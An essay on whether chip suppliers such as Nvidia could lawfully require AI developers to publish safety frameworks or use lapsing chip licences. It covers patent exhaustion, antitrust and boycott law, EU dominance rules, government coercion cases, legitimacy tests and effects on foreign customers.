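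In May 2017 the Supreme Court ruled against Lexmark, holding that a company that sells a patented item loses all its patent rights in that item, whatever restrictions it tries to attach (Justia, *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc*, 2017). This rule, called patent exhaustion, also applies to items sold abroad (SCOTUSblog, *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc*). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2017) traces the reasoning to an old common-law principle that a seller who gives up its whole interest in a thing generally can't restrict what happens to it next. The Court did not want goods to carry a "legal cloud on title" from one buyer to the next (quoted in Rantanen).

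If Nvidia sold chips to a neocloud that then resold them to a developer with no safety framework, Nvidia could not sue the developer for patent infringement. It also could not use its patents against a later owner who found a way around a lapsing licence.

LESI (2018), an association of licensing professionals, points out that the Court left open whether a seller could enforce such restrictions as contract terms. A commentary on JD Supra qualifies that option with the words "however ineffective". Even if a neocloud copied Nvidia's terms into its agreements with tenants and later buyers, the neocloud might be the only party able to sue someone who broke them.

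Damages are another weakness, because courts normally award what the breach cost the other party, and Nvidia loses nothing when a customer releases an untested model. The contract could fix a sum in advance, but American courts won't enforce one that is far out of proportion to the likely loss, because they regard it as a penalty. The $100 million deposit that the payment studies suggest could fail on this ground. English courts are more permissive. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 parking charge although the company managing the car park had lost nothing when the driver overstayed. A supplier's simplest remedy is to stop delivering, which it can do without going to court.

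Suppliers have more legal control over software than over chips they have sold. Chips need drivers and firmware, which are protected by copyright and which suppliers license rather than sell. Ropes & Gray notes that, under the Lexmark opinion, a licence can carry restrictions that a sale cannot. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *Vernor v. Autodesk* that customers of Autodesk's design program were only licensees and could not pass on their copies.

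The same court limited this power three months later, in a case about software that automatically played the online game *World of Warcraft*. It held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term protects one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy, and that the game's ban on automated play did not. A term requiring a published safety framework would probably fail the same test, so the supplier could sue only for breach of contract and would again have to prove a loss. A 2012 ruling against Oracle also allows customers in the European Union to resell a permanent software licence bought with a single payment.

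A chip supplier that uses a lapsing licence would need to sue only if somebody bypassed it. American copyright law forbids breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. The printer company Lexmark won an injunction under that ban against a maker of replacement microchips, but a federal appeals court threw it out in 2004, partly because anyone who owned the printer could already read the program that the lock was meant to protect. A chip supplier would have a better case if it encrypted the firmware, so that the lock did control access.

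Customers could also challenge the lock itself. In 2022, Germany's highest civil court decided a similar dispute involving drivers who owned their electric cars but rented the batteries. The rental terms let a finance company remotely block recharging after ending the contract. The court struck out the clause because it left drivers with unusable cars unless they sued, when the company should have been the one to sue. Businesses that buy data-centre chips get less protection than consumers, but a court might well ask whether a supplier should also have to sue before slowing a customer's chips.

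A supplier could avoid patent exhaustion by renting out its chips instead of selling them. IBM long preferred to rent out its machines, but in 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to sell them as well.

### When one supplier may refuse a customer

American antitrust law gives a single company wide freedom to choose its customers. In United States v. Colgate (1919), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may announce in advance the conditions on which it will refuse to sell, provided it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. If Nvidia published a framework condition and applied it to every customer, the condition would fit this rule well.

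The exceptions to a supplier's right to refuse customers mostly concern refusals that hurt a competitor. In 1951 the Supreme Court ruled against an Ohio newspaper that refused advertisers who also bought time on a local radio station. Nvidia would break the same rule if it refused to sell chips to a developer for using TPUs and cited a missing safety framework as the excuse. In 1985 the Court went further and required cooperation with a competitor, ruling against a dominant ski company that had stopped sharing a lift ticket with its smaller rival. It has since described that case as near the outer limit of antitrust liability.

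Most AI developers don't compete with Nvidia, which makes a refusal to supply them easier to defend. However, Nvidia has moved into software and models and has been in talks to buy or invest further in Reflection AI, a developer of open models (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The more models Nvidia owns, the more a refusal to supply another developer looks like an attack on a rival.

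### When several suppliers refuse together

A customer that Nvidia refused could go to AMD or Google, so the framework condition would work much better if all three applied it. But an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer is a group boycott, which courts treat much more harshly than a single supplier's refusal to sell.

In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers who refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The designers argued that copying was wrongful, but the Court said this would not excuse the boycott. The Court also counted the guild's system of rules, fines and appeals against it, calling the guild an "extra-governmental agency". If chip suppliers enforced safety requirements jointly, procedures such as appeals would make their scheme fairer but would also make it look more like a private government.

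A 1961 case is even closer to the framework condition. A gas industry association tested burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed, and its member utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. One manufacturer complained that the tests were arbitrary and that its competitors influenced them. The Court let the case proceed without requiring the manufacturer to show that the refusal had harmed the market as a whole.

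Courts have been somewhat more lenient toward boycotts since 1985, mostly reserving automatic condemnation for boycotters that control something the victim needs to compete, but advanced chips would surely qualify. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

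Suppliers could still legally adopt the same rule. Each could decide on its own to require compliance with a public standard, since copying a competitor's announced policy isn't a conspiracy. They could also describe a joint plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The Defense Production Act of 1950 has also given companies an antitrust defence for agreements made under government supervision, which federal emergency officials used in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. A statute that ordered every supplier to refuse the same customers would remove the antitrust problem. *Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield, 2023) lists agreements on hardware security among the competition issues in the chip supply chain but does not analyse how the law would apply to them.

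### How European law differs

European law puts more duties on a dominant company acting alone. Courts presume that a company with a market share of 50% or more is dominant, and most estimates put Nvidia above that. A dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to harm competition, and the European Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

In 1978 the EU's top court held that United Brands, a banana company, had abused its dominant position by cutting off a Danish customer that had promoted a competitor's bananas. A dominant supplier may not stop serving a long-standing customer whose orders are normal unless it has an objective justification. New customers have weaker rights and must usually show that they cannot do business without the product. The framework condition would therefore be easier to apply to new customers than to existing ones.

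Hilti, which makes nail guns, tried to stop people from using other companies' nails in its tools and argued that safety justified this because the nails were dangerous. An EU court ruled in 1991 that a dominant company should not act on its own to remove products it considers dangerous when public authorities have the power to act. Hilti was protecting its own nail sales, so the case differs from that of a chip supplier with no competing product. But the reasoning would count heavily against a private safety rule stricter than the EU's AI Act. Requiring developers only to show that they had met their duties under the act would carry much less legal risk.

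Regulators may not believe a chip supplier's promise to enforce safety requirements evenly. When Nvidia tried to buy the chip designer Arm, it offered to keep Arm a neutral supplier to Nvidia's competitors. The European Commission found the offer inadequate, and Nvidia eventually gave up the deal, as Belfield recounts.

### Inquiries into Nvidia

Competition authorities are already asking whether Nvidia treats its customers fairly. The American investigation began under President Biden and covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured buyers, according to Stan. By mid-November 2026, three Justice Department proceedings could involve the company, one of them on antitrust, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *Semafor*. The department has also looked at individual deals, including whether Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, another chip company, and hired its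 founder to avoid a merger review, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

The Justice Department is also asking whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open AI models, would give Nvidia control of a key route for models to reach users. Stan reports that Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The purchase could make Nvidia a better enforcer of safety requirements, since it could refuse to host an untested model as well as refuse to sell chips to its developer, but the department is worried about this combination of powers.

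France is probably the closest to a decision. Its competition authority raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023 and warned in 2024 about the industry's dependence on CUDA. In July 2026 its chief investigator said the inquiry was near its end but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). Stan described the investigation as still open in late October. The European Commission has been less active. It began collecting views informally in 2023, and Kirkwood mentions no formal case in her December 2025 account.

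It is unclear whether China is still investigating Nvidia over promises it made when it bought the network equipment maker Mellanox. Chinese regulators had made a preliminary finding against Nvidia for selling weaker chips in China, as American export controls required. Kirkwood reports that China dropped the investigation after a trade agreement with the United States, but a summary of Nvidia's annual report by Game Industry Library (2026), published two months later, still lists possible penalties. The later source is better evidence of what Nvidia considered a risk, though companies often keep old risks in their annual reports. Either way, a supplier that enforces one country's rules can be punished for it in another.

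### Stakes in customers

Nvidia invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds in its 2026 financial year, mostly to support young AI companies, according to Game Industry Library. It has invested in the neocloud CoreWeave, and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. A supplier that cuts off a customer it partly owns loses both the sale and some of the value of its shares in that customer.

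In the earlier example, a supplier would lose $200 million of margin by enforcing a rule. Suppose it also owned 5% of a developer worth $20 billion, and cutting off the developer's chips reduced that value by a tenth. The supplier would then lose another $100 million. With a 10% chance of punishment for doing nothing, the fine needed to make it act would rise from $2 billion to $3 billion.

The conflict of interest can also make a supplier too strict, because refusing chips to a developer helps the competitors in which the supplier holds shares. An outside certifier would reduce the temptation to be too strict or too lenient, since the supplier would no longer judge whether a safety framework was good enough.

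Nvidia has also tried helping neoclouds pay for its chips in return for a share of their revenue. It halted these arrangements less than two months after starting them, according to The Datatech Times' *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears* (2026). According to the French trade publication LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026), the financing exposed Nvidia to an antitrust suit.

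### Requests from officials

An official who wants a chip supplier to cut off a developer could issue a rule or call the supplier. The First Amendment limits such calls when the aim is to suppress speech. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), a sheriff had written to Visa and Mastercard, which he had no authority to regulate. The appeals court held that his lack of authority did not matter, because he had written in his official capacity and hinted at prosecution. He was free to criticise Backpage in public but not to threaten the companies that served it.

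In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing their unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups such as the National Rifle Association. She also sent insurers and banks official letters urging them to reconsider such ties. The Court held that, if the allegations were true, she had used her power over insurers to punish the NRA's advocacy. To decide whether a request is coercive, courts consider factors such as its wording, whether the official had power over the recipient, whether the recipient took it as a threat, and whether it mentioned bad consequences.

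Almost any quiet request to Nvidia from the Commerce Department would raise concerns under this test, since Nvidia needs the department's licences to sell many of its chips abroad. It would be difficult, though, to prove that such a request led Nvidia to refuse a developer. A month after *Vullo*, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court turned away social media users who blamed officials for the removal of their posts, because the platforms had their own reasons for removing them. A supplier that had already announced a framework condition would also have its own reason for refusing a developer, which would hide any political motive.

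The protection also covers only speech. A developer would have a strong claim if officials asked Nvidia to refuse to supply it because its chatbot criticised the president, but it might have no First Amendment claim if they asked Nvidia to let its licences lapse because a training run seemed dangerous, even if they were wrong about the danger. Suing may also bring little compensation, since an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages.

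A statute differs from a quiet government request because legislators vote on it in public, it applies to every supplier, and courts can check whether officials followed it. Some official orders fall between the two. In 2022, the US government sent Nvidia a letter requiring licences for some chip exports to China. The letter had legal force, but it was addressed to a single company, and the public learned of it because Nvidia disclosed it to investors.

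### Five tests of legitimacy

Even a lawful rule can be unfair to those it binds. Here, an enforcer's legitimacy means its standing with those people, judged by whether someone with the right to do so authorised the rule, whether the rule is published, and whether the enforcer gives reasons, lets customers appeal and can be held to account.

| Test | Supplier acting alone | Supplier acting under a statute | Supplier acting under an international agreement |
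|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The customer's signature, often given for lack of a real alternative | The legislature of the supplier's country | Every government that joins |
| Published rules | Only if the supplier chooses | Yes, apart from letters to single companies | The main rules, though perhaps not the technical details |
| Reasons | None required | Depends on the statute | Depends on the agreement |
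| Appeal | A lawsuit over the contract, at most | Courts, unless the statute limits them | Often open only to governments |
| Accountability | Shareholders, competition authorities and the press | Voters in one country | Member governments |

A supplier acting alone could voluntarily pass some of these tests by publishing the framework condition, giving reasons for each refusal and paying an independent panel to hear appeals. So far, Nvidia has announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement publicly, but its limit on foreign cloud companies' revenue from China became known through press reports. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia is looking for a chief compliance officer from outside the company, who will report to Huang and the board. That should help with internal discipline, but it gives customers no way to appeal a decision they think is unfair.

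A statute provides better authorisation for enforcement, but American export law shows that it can still provide weak rights of appeal. Congress exempted export controls from the general law that requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets courts review their decisions. Companies can appeal within the Commerce Department, but judges rarely question its decisions. Modelling a safety statute on ordinary product regulation instead of export law would avoid this weakness.

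Political influence can also weaken accountability under a statute. According to Newsday, the approval of licences to sell H200 chips to China reflected Huang's close relationship with President Trump. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that in November 2026 the senior Democrats on two congressional committees began investigating the administration's dealings with Nvidia. Democrats were then in the minority on both committees, so they could not issue subpoenas without Republican support.

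An international agreement could include the customer's own government, which neither of the other arrangements does. But international bodies can treat individuals unfairly. In 2001 the European Union froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had put him on a terrorism list without giving him a hearing. The EU's top court annulled the freeze against him in 2008 because he had been denied a hearing, and in 2009 the UN created an independent office to review such listings.

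The lapsing licence needs a better appeal system than the framework condition, because a developer refused for lack of a framework can publish one, but a developer whose chips slow down loses money every hour. The Icelandic courts took 21 months to finally decide the WikiLeaks payment case, a large part of a chip's useful life. If the chips kept running at full speed during the appeal, it would have to take a few days at most, because a large cluster can complete a dangerous training run in about a month.

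### Customers abroad

Many countries depend on chips and computing power that foreign companies control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered GPUs. Companies elsewhere have to send their data abroad or make do with ordinary servers. If either Nvidia or Congress adopted the framework condition, a company in Kenya or Peru would have to satisfy a rule that no one in its country had voted on.

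The American draft rule from March 2026 shows how far such demands could go. Capacity's *Washington* (2026) reports that the rule might have required larger buyers anywhere in the world to disclose their business models in detail and accept visits from American officials. Governments in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia were meanwhile spending heavily on national AI programmes to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. The American government shelved the draft, but any safety requirement that relied on American control of chips would meet the same objection about dependence.

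Governments can also forbid their companies to comply with foreign rules. A European regulation from 1996 bars companies in the EU from following certain American sanctions, such as those on Cuba. If the EU extended the regulation to cover an American chip rule, a European cloud company would have to choose between breaking European law and losing its chips.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives people to smugglers, foreign providers and unmonitored tools. This fits the record of smuggling and overseas rentals since 2022. Gomes proposes an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, combined with controls built into chips that check how the chips are used. This remedy is less certain, because the most ambitious of these controls don't exist yet.

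Building such a body would also take time. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1953 and it opened in 1957, but inspections covering all of a country's nuclear material came only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could reach an agreement much sooner because they host most of the chokepoints, but customers elsewhere would still have no say in the rules.

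### Fear of criticising Nvidia

Outsiders can hold a private enforcer to account only if they feel free to criticise it. Some think-tank researchers who work on AI policy are reportedly afraid to publish work that goes against Nvidia's interests, and there are rumours of attempts to get critics fired. Some AI companies reportedly disagree with Nvidia's policy positions but keep quiet because speaking out could hurt their business. These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, and none includes proof that Nvidia retaliated against anyone.

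Customers' fear of retaliation from Nvidia matters even if it is unfounded, since a customer that stays quiet to protect its chip supply won't report unfair treatment. That fear would probably grow if Nvidia could also refuse to sell chips on safety grounds, because a critic whose order arrived late could not tell whether the reason was a shortage, a safety concern or retaliation. Publishing the number of refusals and the reasons for them would help, but having a separate certifier make the decision would help more.

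### The arguments for and against private enforcement

The best argument for letting suppliers act on their own is that nobody else can act soon enough. By early December 2026, Congress had considered the Chip Security Act for about 19 months without passing it, whereas Nvidia could add a framework condition to its next contract. Nvidia also sells in countries with no AI law and no agency that could enforce one. Governments lack staff too; for example, the United States had a single export officer covering Southeast Asia.

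Critics can reply that a supplier acts quickly only at the point of sale. Refusing the next delivery doesn't stop a developer from using the chips it already has. The lapsing licence would solve that, but it is years from being ready, and Nvidia opposes anything like it. In a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025), Nvidia argued partly against *secret* backdoors. A licence that customers knew about would not be secret, though attackers could still exploit it.

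Nvidia also lacks the expertise to judge a safety framework. If it accepted any published document, a developer could comply with two pages of vague promises. If it assessed the contents, it would need a staff of evaluators and would be deciding how safe AI has to be. It could avoid this by relying on a public body or an independent tester, but someone would have to set up and fund that evaluator, so the lack of public capacity would again be a problem.

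The main argument against private enforcement is that it gives a company with its own interests the power to decide who may build AI, and that others will want to use that power. Russia's internet regulator, for example, made heavy use of Apple's system for removing apps. If a chip supplier could slow down a customer's machines for safety reasons, governments would soon ask it to do so for other reasons. Private rules may also let legislators delay passing laws.

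Supporters can answer that Nvidia already has much of this power. It decides whose orders to fill first during a shortage, and it doesn't have to explain its choices. A published framework condition would at least make one use of that power visible, and customers could point to the rule if Nvidia applied it unevenly. I find this fairly convincing for the framework condition, which changes little about what Nvidia can already do, but it fails for the lapsing licence, which would give Nvidia a new power over delivered chips.
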